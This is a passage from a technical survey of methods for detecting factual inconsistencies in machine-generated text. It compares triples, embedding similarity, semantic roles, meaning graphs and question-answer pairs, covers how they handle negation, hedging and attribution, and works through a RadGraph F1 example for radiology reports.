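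Current quality tests are weaker than this. *CREDENCE* (2026), a system for splitting claims, measures coverage as the share of a sentence's named entities that appear in its parts. In its example, a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity and his Nobel Prize gets full marks because its two parts keep every name and date. Like a name check, this test would not detect a "not" dropped from one of the parts.

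In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 works, up to the end of August 2026, on formal methods for fact-checking, meaning methods whose results a second program can verify. They found no accepted criterion for when splitting a claim into atoms preserves the conditions under which it is true. They followed citations instead of screening every publication, and they don't claim that no such criterion exists.

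Without a criterion for whether splitting a sentence into units preserves its truth, even a formal proof about the units guarantees nothing about the original sentence. Kekatos and colleagues propose stating the criterion in natural logic, a way of reasoning directly about the words of a sentence instead of translating them into formulas, and then testing existing splitting methods against it. They add that a split can preserve truth and still lose what a sentence implies. "Finch resigned after the court dismissed the case" may suggest to a reader that the dismissal led to the resignation, although the sentence states only the order of the two events.

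## Errors in the predicate

A predicate error names the right participants but misstates what happened between them. If Marlow Labs sued Teska in 2019, then "Marlow Labs acquired Teska in 2019" contains a predicate error. Swapped roles and wrong circumstances are different errors because the verb is still correct. "Teska sued Marlow Labs in 2019" swaps the roles, and "Marlow Labs sued Teska in 2018" gets a circumstance wrong, in this case the date.

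Pagnoni and colleagues classify all three kinds of error as errors in the *semantic frame*, a description of a single event, relation or state with its participants and circumstances. To catch them, a checker has to record the verb, each participant's role and the circumstances, and then compare each strictly enough. A plain triple has room for the verb and two roles, so in principle it can expose the takeover and the swapped roles, although in practice both can still pass.

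### How a wrong relation passes

If an extractor's fixed schema covers ownership but not lawsuits, neither sentence produces a triple, so the comparison misses the swapped roles and the wrong year. The takeover does produce a triple, (Teska, owned by, Marlow Labs), but it has no counterpart in the source, so Goodrich and colleagues' filter would ignore it.

Some checks test only whether two entities are related at all. One of Goodrich and colleagues' classifiers works this way, so "sued" and "acquired" both count as "related". If such a check also ignores the order of the names, it accepts the swapped roles too. This classifier gave the altered Wikipedia texts a lower score than any other extractor did, which seems to count in its favor. But that test could not reveal this weakness, because the alterations exchanged dates, places and people and left the verbs unchanged.

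A wrong relation can also pass because the matching is too loose. Many programs compare relations by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to words or texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

> cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. If the value exceeds a chosen threshold, the program treats the two relations as equivalent, so "took legal action against" can match "sued".

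*Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (2024) uses such a threshold to compare triples from repeated answers to the same question. A triple gains a point when another answer has a matching subject, a similar relation and a similar object. It loses a point when the subject and object match but the relation does not, since this may indicate a wrong predicate. The penalty is only one point because two entities can have more than one relation. For example, Marlow Labs could have sued Teska and later bought it. But if the embeddings of two opposite relations are too similar, the triple gains a point when it should lose one.

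### Opposites with similar embeddings

Models learn a word's embedding largely from the words around it. "Approved" and "rejected" occur in much the same surroundings, since a board can approve or reject a plan or a budget. In GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, the nearest neighbours of "east" include "west", and those of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive" (Mrkšić et al., 2016, *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*).

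The problem persists when a newer model embeds a whole triple. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes a program that stores search results as triples and merges those with the same meaning. To choose a similarity threshold for merging, its developers had GPT-5.2 write pairs of triples for 19 kinds of variation and measured their similarity with the E5 embedding model. Pairs with the same meaning consistently scored above 0.95. But so did some pairs with the same two entities and different relations, such as "investor in" and "CEO of", and some statements paired with their negations. No threshold can accept all the paraphrases and reject these pairs.

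In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a program that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. When the instruction to "withhold the study drug" from patients with chest tightness became an instruction to administer it, the similarity was 0.9608. The program raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, which scored from 0.832 to 0.9997. Fifteen faithful rewrites scored from 0.869 to 0.993, entirely within the range of those that changed the meaning.

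According to Frias, this happens because the score mostly measures how much the wording changes. A reversal often replaces one word, while a faithful rewording may replace nearly all of them. When he compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine embedding setups distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. Embeddings therefore contain some information about opposites, although this test had only ten pairs of each kind. Triples are a bad case for this method because two triples about Marlow Labs and Teska share most of their words even when their relations differ.

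Larger language models do not obviously solve this problem. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) took sentences built around 1,200 different words and either replaced a word with its opposite or added a negation. They expected these changes to move the embeddings much further than replacing the word with a synonym did, but this did not clearly happen for any model, old or new. They also suspect that the shared wording is the cause.

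Tosun and Ezerceli (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, grouped millions of Turkish terms by meaning and found that raising the threshold often fails to keep opposites apart. They trained a separate classifier to distinguish synonyms, opposites and words of the same category, which reached an average F1 score of 0.90. Mrkšić and colleagues instead used lists of synonyms and opposites to adjust the embeddings themselves, after which "cheaper" was no longer among the nearest neighbours of "expensive". Lists of opposites are of limited use to a consistency checker, though, because most wrong predicates are not opposites of the right ones, as when "acquired" replaces "sued".

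The program that merges search results adds fixed rules. The relations must be similar enough, any numbers must match exactly, and a negated relation cannot match an affirmative one. The program also compares the triples again with one triple's subject and object swapped, so that "A founded B" matches "B was founded by A". This last rule would be harmful in a consistency checker. If the source triple is (Marlow Labs, sued, Teska) and the generated text has (Teska, sued, Marlow Labs), swapping the companies makes the two triples identical, so the program would treat them as a match.

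An entailment model seems the natural replacement for embeddings, and the pipelines described earlier use one as the judge. When Frias tested one on his rewrites, its AUROC was 0.83 on the first set of texts but only 0.53 on a second set from a separate writing session. The second set had only 30 changed and 10 faithful rewrites, so the true value could lie between 0.36 and 0.71, and the result is as much a reason to be wary of small tests as of entailment models.

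### Events with more than two participants

Even with perfect matching, a triple has only two places for participants, and many events have more. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, use the example of Mary, who bought a book and then gave it to John with a smile. The giving involves Mary, the book, John and the smile. A notation that goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson handles this by introducing the event itself, e, and attaching each participant to it:

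> ∃e (Giving(e) ∧ Agent(e, Mary) ∧ Theme(e, book) ∧ Recipient(e, John) ∧ Manner(e, smile))

In words, there was an event of giving in which Mary was the giver, the book was the thing given, John was the recipient, and the manner was a smile. An extractor that can write only triples has to split this event into (Mary, gave, book), (Mary, gave to, John) and so on, which loses the information that these were parts of one event.

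The loss matters as soon as a source contains two events of the same kind. Suppose that it states "Marlow Labs sued Teska in 2019 and Norvik in 2021", and the output exchanges the years. Both texts can yield the same four triples:

- (Marlow Labs, sued, Teska)
- (Marlow Labs, sued, Norvik)
- (Marlow Labs, sued in, 2019)
- (Marlow Labs, sued in, 2021)

The output gets a perfect score although both dates are wrong. ∃e (P(e) ∧ Q(e)) entails ∃e P(e) ∧ ∃e Q(e), but the converse does not hold. If there was a lawsuit against Teska and there was a lawsuit in 2021, they may be different lawsuits.

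In response, researchers have used representations that are more detailed than a triple. These representations differ mainly in how much of an event they keep together for comparison with the source.

### Judging each grammatical link

A *dependency parse* links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and labels the link. In "Teska sued Marlow Labs", it links "Teska" to "sued" with the label "subject" and "Labs" to "sued" with the label "object". In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) trained a model to decide, for each link, or *arc*, whether the source supports the relation it expresses.

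The model reads the source and the output together and computes a vector for every word. For each arc in the output, a small classifier takes the vectors of the two words it connects and the arc's label, and returns the probability that the source supports the arc. The sentence's score is the average of these probabilities. One unsupported arc should be enough to reject a sentence, but Goyal and Durrett found the lowest arc score too unstable to use.

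A wrong verb affects every arc attached to it, while a wrong year affects only one. The classifier judges two words at a time, but their vectors also depend on the rest of both texts. This context is useful for information the arcs leave out, such as negation and quantity.

Labelling arcs by hand is difficult, so Goyal and Durrett generated the labels automatically. They had a model write ten rewordings of each sentence. They counted arcs from a known good paraphrase as supported, and new arcs in the three lowest-ranked rewordings as unsupported. On 100 sentence pairs, these labels agreed with manual ones 82 percent of the time. Swapping random words is a simpler way to create errors, but it worked badly. A model trained on such swaps classified 98.5 percent of arcs correctly when the test errors were also swaps, but 71.6 percent when they came from a real rewording model, and only 29.6 percent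 on harmless synonym replacements.

The main test used 373 sentences from news articles, each paired with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. The arc model scored the correct one higher in 83.6 percent of cases, nearly the same as people, at 83.9 percent. An ordinary entailment model of the same size did so in 82.0 percent, or six fewer cases. At some points in its training, the entailment model did better than the arc model's best result, but its accuracy on ordinary entailment could not be used to identify those points. The arc model's lead was larger when both kinds of model were trained on the same number of examples from one entailment dataset, with 78.5 percent against 68.8 for the entailment model.

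Goyal and Durrett found that the arc model was good at detecting swapped subjects and objects but less accurate on synonyms. In one example, it gave a low score to a sentence that replaced "variations" with "changes". Ranking two sentences is easier than accepting or rejecting one because it needs no threshold.

### Tuples with a slot for each role

A *semantic role* is the part a participant plays in an event, whatever its grammatical position. In "Teska was sued by Marlow Labs", Teska is the grammatical subject, but Marlow Labs is the *agent*, the one who acts, and Teska is the *patient*, the one acted on. A checker that compares roles can therefore accept a passive sentence and still reject one that swaps the agent and patient.

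*Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* introduces SRLScore, a measure that uses tuples with seven slots: agent, negation, relation, patient, recipient, time and location. The sentence "Mueller gave Mary a book yesterday in Berlin" fits into a single tuple, with only the negation slot empty. The tuple has no slot for manner, so it would omit a phrase such as "with a smile".

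The program extracts tuples from both the source and the output. For an output tuple f and a source tuple g, it calculates

> S(f, g) = Σ wᵢ · sim(fᵢ, gᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

where both sums run over the slots that f fills, wᵢ is the weight of a slot, and sim is 1 for identical entries. Each output tuple receives its best score against any source tuple, and the final score is the average. Leaving out the empty slots means that an output loses nothing by omitting a date.

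With equal weights and exact matching, "Marlow Labs acquired Teska in 2019" scores 0.75, because only the relation is wrong among its four slots. Replacing a lawsuit with a takeover therefore lowers the score only as much as a wrong year would. In the example with two lawsuits, however, swapping the years does lower the score, because each tuple keeps the defendant and the year together.

The four extra slots helped a little. The best correlation with human ratings was higher than for a three-slot version that keeps only agent, relation and patient, rising from 0.62 to 0.67 on QAGS-C, from 0.13 to 0.20 on QAGS-X and from 0.41 to 0.43 on SummEval, the three collections of news summaries used for GraphEval. The gains were statistically significant only on SummEval, the largest collection. The scoring rule mattered more. On QAGS-C, the three-slot version scored 0.45 with Goodrich and colleagues'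 filter, compared with its best score of 0.62.

Two summaries show the remaining weaknesses. One reported the retirement of the cricketer James Tremlett, who is Chris Tremlett in the source. It scored 0.87 because nearly everything else matched, but human raters rejected it. The other reported that the head of the advertising group Dentsu would "resign", where the source had "step down". The raters accepted this summary, but it scored 0.10. The role labeller had reduced "step down" to "step", which is even harder to match with "resign".

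The extraction is also slow. SRLScore took 2.35 seconds per summary, or 19.32 with coreference resolution, compared with about 0.2 seconds for a score based directly on a language model.

*Span-Level Hallucination Detection for LLM-Generated Answers* (2025) applies the same idea to chatbot answers, checking verbs and their arguments against retrieved text. Its example is a sentence about Petra van Staveren winning a silver medal in the men's 10 km walk at the 2008 Olympics. It lists the verb, the winner, the medal and the Games as units to check, but not the 10 km walk, so the check would miss the error if only the event were wrong.

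### Graphs of sentence meaning

A graph can hold events that are part of other events. *Abstract Meaning Representation*, or AMR, represents a sentence as a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose edges are roles. An event is a node with an edge for each participant, much like e in Davidson's notation. Sentences with the same meaning should receive similar graphs even when their wording differs.

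Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *FactGraph*, illustrate the benefit with an article in which Donald Trump had considered firing the special counsel Robert Mueller, and a summary in which Trump had said he would fire him. Both texts could yield a triple in which Trump fires Mueller. In the article's graph, however, the firing is attached to a "consider" node, which is missing from the summary's graph.

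FactGraph selects the five source sentences most similar to the summary sentence and converts them and the summary sentence into graphs. One part of the model processes the graphs, another processes the plain text, and a classifier combines their outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained and tested it on 9,567 human judgements of news summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy for FactGraph and for FactCC+, a text-only classifier trained on the same judgements plus artificial errors.

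| Test summaries | FactCC+ | FactGraph |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83.9 | 87.6 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| XSum | 58.3 | 69.9 |

The scores for all summaries combined are higher than those for either collection, probably because most of the CNN/DailyMail summaries were consistent and most of the XSum ones were not. A model can therefore raise its combined score by recognising which collection a summary comes from. The scores for each collection are a better guide, and FactGraph's lead is larger on those.

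The graphs contribute only modestly to this lead. On the development data, a version with only text scored 88.4, a version with only graphs 77.7, and the full model 91.2. The comparison slightly disadvantages the graphs, which covered five sentences while the text version had the whole article. But Ribeiro and colleagues also note that AMR omits verb tense, so "will dismiss" and "dismissed" can produce the same graph. Scores based on graph overlap, without a trained model, had a correlation of at most 0.13 with human ratings, no better than scores based on counting shared words.

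The method depends on the program that produces the graphs. *AMRFact* (2023) describes a later system that instead uses AMR to create training data. It converts correct summaries into graphs, alters the graphs to introduce errors and turns them back into sentences. A text classifier then learns from these examples. Mistakes in the graphs can still spoil the training data, though a filter removes some of the bad examples.

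### Question-and-answer pairs

Few people can read a dependency parse or an AMR graph, which makes it hard to collect human judgements about their parts. Cattan and colleagues therefore express each link between a predicate and an argument as a short question with its answer. "Marlow Labs sued Teska in 2019" becomes three pairs:

- Who sued someone? Marlow Labs.
- Who did someone sue? Teska.
- When did someone sue someone? In 2019.

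Their method, QASemConsistency, uses a trained parser to write the pairs for verbs and for nouns that describe events, such as "death". A person or a model then decides whether the source supports each pair, and the score is the share of supported pairs.

The main example is an article about Gareth Colfer-Williams, who died during a measles epidemic in Swansea. Tests confirmed that he had measles, but the post-mortem could not establish whether it killed him. An inquest was due to open and be adjourned the following Tuesday. A machine-written summary states that he died of measles, the inquest has already opened, and the post-mortem failed to establish how he caught the disease. The table lists the twelve pairs in shortened form.

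| Predicate | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| died | who died: a man | how: from measles |
| failed | what failed: the examination | to do what: establish how he got the illness |
| got | who: the man; what: measles | |
| opened | | what: an inquest into the man's death |
| establish | what did not establish it: the examination | what it did not establish: how he got the illness |
| examination | who was examined: the man; when: after death | why: to establish how he got the illness |

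The score is 7/12, or 0.58. A method that splits the summary into short claims gives 1/5, because it counts the whole claim "The man died of measles" as wrong, even though the man did die. The pairs show that the mistake is the cause of death.

The five unsupported pairs come from only three mistakes, because the wrong purpose of the examination appears under "failed", "establish" and "examination". The inquest's wrong time has no pair of its own and appears instead as an unsupported answer about what has been opened. This kind of score therefore depends partly on how many predicates surround an error.

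Cattan and colleagues collected human verdicts on 3,098 pairs from about 150 news summaries, biographies and answers from AI search engines. For 27 percent of the predicates, the source supported some pairs but not others, so a single verdict for the whole predicate would have hidden part of the result. Annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.67 to 0.79, compared with 0.35 for earlier annotators who marked individual words in summaries.

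Checking the pairs also exposed errors that word marking had missed. Of 74 news summaries, the new annotators found unsupported pairs in ten that the earlier annotators had passed, and seven of those ten did contain errors. In one, the United States suspended talks with Russia meant to "broker" a ceasefire in Syria, but in the source the talks were meant to "sustain" one. A reader who is checking names and main events can easily overlook a wrong verb in a statement of purpose.

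People judged which of two summaries of the same article was more consistent. The difference between the summaries' overall scores had a correlation of 0.73 with these judgments, compared with 0.11 for word marking. With 37 comparisons, the true correlations could be roughly 0.5 to 0.85 for the overall score and −0.2 to 0.4 for word marking, so the overall score's advantage is probably real. On biographies, older methods did about as well, although that test had only 16 comparisons.

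These correlations are based on human verdicts. When GPT-4o judged the pairs instead, the correlation for news summaries fell from 0.73 to 0.54. Its balanced accuracy on individual pairs was 75.7 percent for summaries, 79.2 for search answers and 82.4 for biographies. MiniCheck, a far smaller entailment model, reached 70.4, 76.3 and 78.0. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

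Judges seem to benefit from the question format itself. When a small model turned the pairs into statements such as "John ate something", the balanced accuracy of Gemma 2 9B fell by 3 to 6 points. Cattan and colleagues suggest that question words such as "who" and "where" make the role explicit. Some of the fall may come from conversion errors.

### How the units treat the three errors

The next table compares the methods whose score is the share of parts that are correct. It assumes perfect parsing and judging, equal weights and exact matching for the role slots, and no separate arc for the word "in".

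| Output | Arcs | Role slots | Question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marlow Labs acquired Teska in 2019." | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0/3 |
| "Teska sued Marlow Labs in 2019." | 2/4 | 2/4 | 1/3 |
| "Marlow Labs sued Teska in 2018." | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2/3 |

Checks based on arcs or pairs penalise a wrong verb most heavily, because every part of the event mentions it. But if the judge receives only one pair at a time, it can miss a false sentence that even a plain triple would catch. Suppose that in the source Marlow Labs sued Teska and Teska sued Norvik, but in the output Marlow Labs sued Norvik. The source supports both of the output's pairs, "Who sued someone? Marlow Labs" and "Who did someone sue? Norvik", so the false sentence passes. The triple (Marlow Labs, sued, Norvik) would expose the error because it has no match in the source. Cattan and colleagues' annotators could avoid missing such errors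 because they also had the full output in front of them.

The method also doesn't separate every detail. If a source mentions John's red car and the output says his blue car was damaged in an accident, the parser produces the question-answer pair "What was damaged? John's blue car". The source supports the damage but not the colour, yet the pair gets only one verdict. Cattan and colleagues attribute this to the parser handling only verbs and nouns, and propose adding pairs for adjectives.

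### Parser errors and the number of judgements

The programs that produce richer units also make mistakes. Cattan and colleagues' parser had an F1 score of 75.9 percent for verbs and 72.4 for nouns, even though answers that only partly overlapped the right one counted as correct. As with triples, the checker can miss an error if the parser omits a pair, and can lower the score of a correct output if the parser invents one. For the human annotation, a preliminary step removed some of the bad pairs, but an automatic checker would have to remove them itself.

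Finer units also mean more judgements. An average sentence in the data produced 6.3 pairs, compared with 4.1 short claims. A five-sentence answer therefore has about 31 pairs, and a judge that gets a fifth of them wrong will return about six wrong verdicts. Some of these errors cancel out in an overall score, but not for an editor who wants to know which words to correct.

*MedHal-Loc* (2026), which tests whether detectors can locate errors in medical texts, suggests that plain triples are a poor basis for doing so. A pipeline based on triples had the second-best average F1 score for deciding whether a text contained an error, but did no better than chance at locating it. When the wrong relation was "protective against their growth", the pipeline extracted only useless triples, and for some other errors it extracted none. Methods that divided the text into clauses, sentences or marked passages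 covered at least 99.7 percent of it and located errors much better. A clause keeps the verb, its participants and its circumstances together without needing a parser to identify them, but the judge still has to work out which part is wrong.

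## Negation, uncertainty and attribution

A text can do more with a relation than assert it. It can also deny the relation, call it possible or report it as somebody's claim. *Polarity* is whether a statement is affirmed or denied, and a plain triple has no place for it, nor for doubt or for a speaker. All five of these outputs contain the triple (court, dismissed, case):

| Output | Polarity | Certainty | Speaker |
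|---|---|---|---|
| "The court dismissed the case." | affirmed | certain | none named |
| "The court did not dismiss the case." | denied | certain | none named |
| "The court may have dismissed the case." | affirmed | possible | none named |
| "According to Teska, the court dismissed the case." | affirmed | certain | Teska |
| "Teska denies that the court dismissed the case." | denied | certain | Teska |

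The source about Marlow Labs supports the first output and contradicts the second. The third is literally true but suggests a doubt that the source doesn't contain. The source doesn't settle the last two, because it never reports what Teska says. A checker that reduces all five outputs to the same triple accepts them all.

### Where "not" goes in a triple

A fixed schema has a relation such as "place of birth", but usually none for a place where somebody was not born. Goodrich and colleagues expected their extractors to have trouble with "not", but did not measure how often they got it wrong.

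An output can contradict the reference summary without getting a lower score. Suppose the reference says that Finch founded Marlow Labs, and the output says that she did not. If the extractor ignores the "not", it produces the founding triple, which matches the reference and counts as a correct fact. If it treats the denial as the absence of a relation, it produces no triple, and the score depends on the other triples.

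Open extraction can keep the negation by writing "did not dismiss" as the relation, but the comparison may still miss the error. The filter by Goodrich and colleagues and the first version of the relation matching rate both ignore (court, did not dismiss, case) because the source has no triple with that relation. A comparison of embeddings may treat "did not dismiss" as equivalent to "dismissed".

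### Negation without "not"

"Marlow Labs failed to sue Teska" contains none of the usual negating words, yet it means there was no lawsuit. "Marlow Labs denied suing Teska" leaves open whether there was one, since it reports only the company's position. An extractor therefore has to account for how each verb affects the statement that follows it.

Shortening a sentence is risky for the same reason. The guidelines for *BenchIEFL* (Lamarche and Langlais, 2024), a set of reference triples for testing open extraction, allow "Sam managed to convince John" to be shortened to (Sam, convinced, John). Dropping "managed to" keeps the meaning, but dropping "failed to" from "failed to convince" would reverse it.

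A prefix or suffix can also negate a word, as in "invalid" or "useless". These negations usually survive extraction because the extractor copies the whole word. The checker then has the harder task of recognising that "invalid" and "valid" are opposites.

A sentence can imply that something did not happen without using a negative word. Lamarche and Langlais ran seven extractors on a sentence about John Crozier, an aviation pioneer who began building a flying machine in the 1890s but was killed in a feud "before he could complete it". Every extractor produced a triple in which somebody "could complete" the machine or, in one case, "complete" it. None of the triples shows that the machine remained unfinished, so a checker that compared an output with them could find support for the false claim that Crozier completed it.

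### How far a negation reaches

The *scope* of a negation is the part of the statement that it applies to. Compare "The court did not dismiss all the claims" with "The court dismissed none of the claims". If C(x) means that x is one of the claims and D(x) that the court dismissed x, the two sentences are

> not all: ¬∀x (C(x) → D(x))
>
> none: ∀x (C(x) → ¬D(x))

If the court dismissed two claims out of three, the first sentence is true and the second is false. The triple (court, did not dismiss, claims) could come from either. The guidelines for *AnnIE* (2021), a tool for writing reference triples, let annotators treat some quantities as optional, such as "some" in a statement that Mitsubishi controls some major projects. Leaving out "some" does little harm there, but leaving out "all" after "not" gives the two sentences about the claims the same triple.

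Negation also changes what happens when an extractor drops a detail. In the event notation used earlier for Mary's gift, a lawsuit in 2018 is

> ∃e (Suing(e) ∧ Agent(e, Marlow Labs) ∧ Patient(e, Teska) ∧ Time(e, 2018))

"Marlow Labs sued Teska in 2018" entails "Marlow Labs sued Teska", so dropping the year from an affirmative sentence leaves a weaker statement that still follows from it. Negation reverses the direction of entailment. "Marlow Labs did not sue Teska in 2018" does not entail "Marlow Labs did not sue Teska", which is a stronger claim.

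Dropping a detail can hide an error in an affirmative sentence or create one in a negated sentence. For example, if the source puts a lawsuit in 2019, most readers would accept the sentence "There was no lawsuit in 2018," although strictly the source doesn't rule out an earlier lawsuit. Without the year, the sentence becomes "There was no lawsuit," which contradicts the source and would cause a false alarm.

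Splitting a list has the same effect. Extractors normally turn "sued Teska and Norvik" into two triples, and both follow from the sentence. But "Marlow Labs did not sue both Teska and Norvik" means only that at least one of the lawsuits did not happen. Splitting it into two negated triples would deny both lawsuits, including the one reported in the source. Lamarche and Langlais tell annotators to separate information only if each part is also true alone. That rule would prevent the mistake if the extractor can recognise when it applies.

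### Comparing hedged statements

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that makes a statement less definite, such as "may", "possibly" or "suspected". Even when the extractor records the hedge, the checker needs a rule for comparing a hedged statement with a definite one. The table applies the strict definition of factual consistency to three outputs and four possible sources.

| Source | Output: "dismissed" | Output: "did not dismiss" | Output: "may have dismissed" |
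|---|---|---|---|
| "The court dismissed the case." | supported | contradicted | supported, but too weak |
| "The court did not dismiss the case." | contradicted | supported | contradicted |
| "The court may have dismissed the case." | unsettled | unsettled | supported |
| "Teska says the court dismissed the case." | unsettled | unsettled | open to dispute |

The comparison between source and output must account for direction, because an output may weaken a claim and stay close to the source, but it may not turn a possibility into a fact. A symmetric similarity score is the same whichever text is the source, so it cannot distinguish these two changes.

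Modal verbs such as "may", "can" and "must" also differ in meaning. *MIST* (2022), a study of these verbs in scientific English, sketches a way to preserve the differences in open extraction. "X can influence Y" becomes (X, hasCapabilityTo_influence, Y), and similar relation names mark what somebody is required or allowed to do. If the doubt concerns the whole statement, the triple gets a separate rating, such as "speculation" or "possible". With this notation, "Teska must pay Marlow Labs" could no longer match a source in which Teska has already paid.

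### Attribution inside the relation

People who write reference triples disagree about what to do with attributed claims. The guidelines in *AnnIE* discuss the sentence "Conspiracy theorists say that Barack Obama was born in Kenya". They treat these two triples as versions of the same fact:

- (Barack Obama, was born in, Kenya)
- (Conspiracy theorists, say that, Barack Obama was born in Kenya)

An extractor gets credit whether it keeps the speaker or leaves the speaker out. The rule was meant to avoid penalising extractors that keep the speaker. But a consistency checker built on an extractor that leaves the speaker out could find support for a claim about someone's birthplace in an article that mentions the claim only to refute it.

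Lamarche and Langlais take the opposite view and require the attribution to be part of the relation. They accept (The earth, is according to an Apple Valley man, flat) from "The earth is flat, according to an Apple Valley man", but reject (The earth, is, flat). They treat speculation the same way. When a company's director of plant sciences says that its chemical spray is gentle on part of a plant, they accept a triple that attributes the claim to the director, but not one that states it as fact.

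Their guidelines led to new reference triples for the 300 sentences of an earlier test set, BenchIE. In a sample of 50 sentences, they found that 15 had at least one old reference triple that was false or did not follow from the sentence. Scores on the new set also better predicted how useful an extractor was for two question-answering tasks and for filling a database, with correlations of 0.94, 0.50 and 0.94, compared with 0.62, 0.31 and 0.63 for the old set. These figures are imprecise because each comparison included at most seven extractors, and none of the tasks was consistency checking.

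For a checker, the main drawback of putting the speaker inside a long relation is that two triples can report the same claim and not match. If the source has "An Apple Valley man says the earth is flat", an extractor may produce (An Apple Valley man, says, the earth is flat). With the speaker inside the relation, the same claim becomes (the earth, is said by an Apple Valley man to be, flat), which has no part in common with the first triple.

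### Separate marks for polarity, modality and attribution

MinIE, an open extractor from 2017, keeps the core triple short and records this information beside it. *OPIEC* (2019), a collection of triples from Wikipedia that uses this format, has a field for positive or negative polarity, a field for certainty or possibility, and a field for attribution. It also stores the words that led to each mark. "According to Teska, the court may not have dismissed the case" could become:

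- Triple: (court, dismissed, case)
- Polarity: negative, because of "not"
- Modality: possibility, because of "may"
- Attribution: Teska, because of "according to"

A checker can first look for a source triple with the same participants and relation, then compare the marks using rules like those in the table above. The semantic-role tuples described earlier have a slot for negation but none for possibility or a speaker.

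But the checker has to use the marks. If it compares only the core triples, this format is worse than writing "did not dismiss" as the relation, because the denial and the assertion have identical triples. MinIE extracted (he, complete, it) from the Crozier sentence, without the "could". Even a mark for possibility would not show that Crozier never finished the machine.

Marking polarity as positive or negative also doesn't record the scope of a negation. "Not all the claims" and "none of the claims" would both be negative. *OPIEC* has a field for quantities, which could preserve the "all", but separate marks for "not" and "all" still don't show which one applies to the other.

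Marks for negation, uncertainty and attribution also help only with triples that the extractor finds. In the *AnnIE* test on 300 sentences, MinIE found 28 percent of the reference facts, and 43 percent of its triples were correct. The real figures are probably higher, because a triple had to match one of the listed wordings exactly. Lamarche and Langlais found that this kind of matching wrongly rejected at least one valid triple in 26 of the 50 sentences they inspected.

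### Absent findings in radiology reports

Radiology is a good test of these ideas because chest X-ray reports often state what the radiologist did not find. "No pneumothorax" means that there is no air between the lung and the chest wall, where it can make the lung collapse. A checker that drops the "no" would record a pneumothorax as present when the report says it is absent.

Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, designed a fixed schema that includes polarity and uncertainty. Its entities are words or phrases rather than names, and there are four types:

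- Anatomy, such as "lung"
- Observation: definitely present
- Observation: uncertain
- Observation: definitely absent

Three relations connect the observations, body parts and descriptive words in a radiology report. *Located at* links an observation to a part of the body, *modify* links a word such as "small" to what it describes, and *suggestive of* links an observation to another that the radiologist infers from it. None of these relations expresses negation, so polarity is marked on the observation. This works because radiology reports mostly list things that are present or absent, whereas news articles mostly report events.

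Radiologists labelled 600 reports, and a model trained on 425 of them labelled 220,763 more. The model-labelled reports contain about 3.5 million observations, of which 23 percent are marked absent and 8 percent uncertain. A schema without these two labels would record almost a third of the observations as if the radiologist had definitely seen them.

The model's F1 scores on reports from the hospital it was trained on were 0.94 for entities and 0.82 for relations. On reports from another hospital, they were 0.91 and 0.73. Two radiologists who labelled the same reports had an agreement score for relations of 0.95 at the first hospital and 0.75 at the second, so the model came close to human agreement at the second. These overall scores do not show how often the model mistakes an absent finding for a present one.

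The scope of negation is also a problem. "No large effusion" rules out a large collection of fluid but allows for a small one. If both "large" and "effusion" are labeled "absent", the graph also rules out the small one.

### Calculating a RadGraph F1 score

RadGraph F1 compares a generated report with one that a radiologist wrote about the same X-ray. The radiologist's report takes the place of the source. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes the calculation:

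1. The extractor turns both reports into graphs, with entities as nodes and relations as edges.
2. The program counts the entities that have the same text and the same label in both graphs.
3. It counts the relations that have the same type and connect the same entities.
4. It calculates one F1 score for entities and another for relations, and averages the two.

If m items match and the two reports contain a and b items, then

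> F1 = 2m / (a + b)

Suppose a radiologist wrote "Small pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." The first sentence reports a little fluid around the lung. The graph has four entities: "small" and "effusion" are present, "pleural" is anatomy and "pneumothorax" is absent. Its two relations are that "small" modifies "effusion" and that "effusion" is located at "pleural".

A generated report leaves out the "no" and reads "Small pleural effusion. Pneumothorax." Three of its four entities match, so the entity score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75. Both relations match, so the relation score is 1, and the average of the two scores is 0.875. The table compares this report with two others.

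| Generated report | Entities | Relations | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Small pleural effusion. Pneumothorax." | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| "Small pleural effusion. Possible pneumothorax." | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| "Pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Without the labels, the first report would score 1.0, because it contains the same entities and relations. But the third report, which only leaves out the word "small", gets the lowest score of the three, because the omission removes an entity and a relation, while the invented pneumothorax changes only one label. The score counts matching parts and does not measure how much an error could harm the patient. It also penalizes a change from "absent" to "uncertain" as much as a change from "absent" to "present".

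Real systems score much lower than these examples. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* gives a typical range of 0.15 to 0.49 and argues that even a perfectly faithful report would score well below 1, because the extractor makes mistakes. This claim is too broad, since a word-for-word copy of the radiologist's report would normally get the same graph, mistakes included, and score 1. A faithful report in different words can lose points because extraction is uneven and because the text of an entity has to match.

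### Agreement with radiologists' error counts

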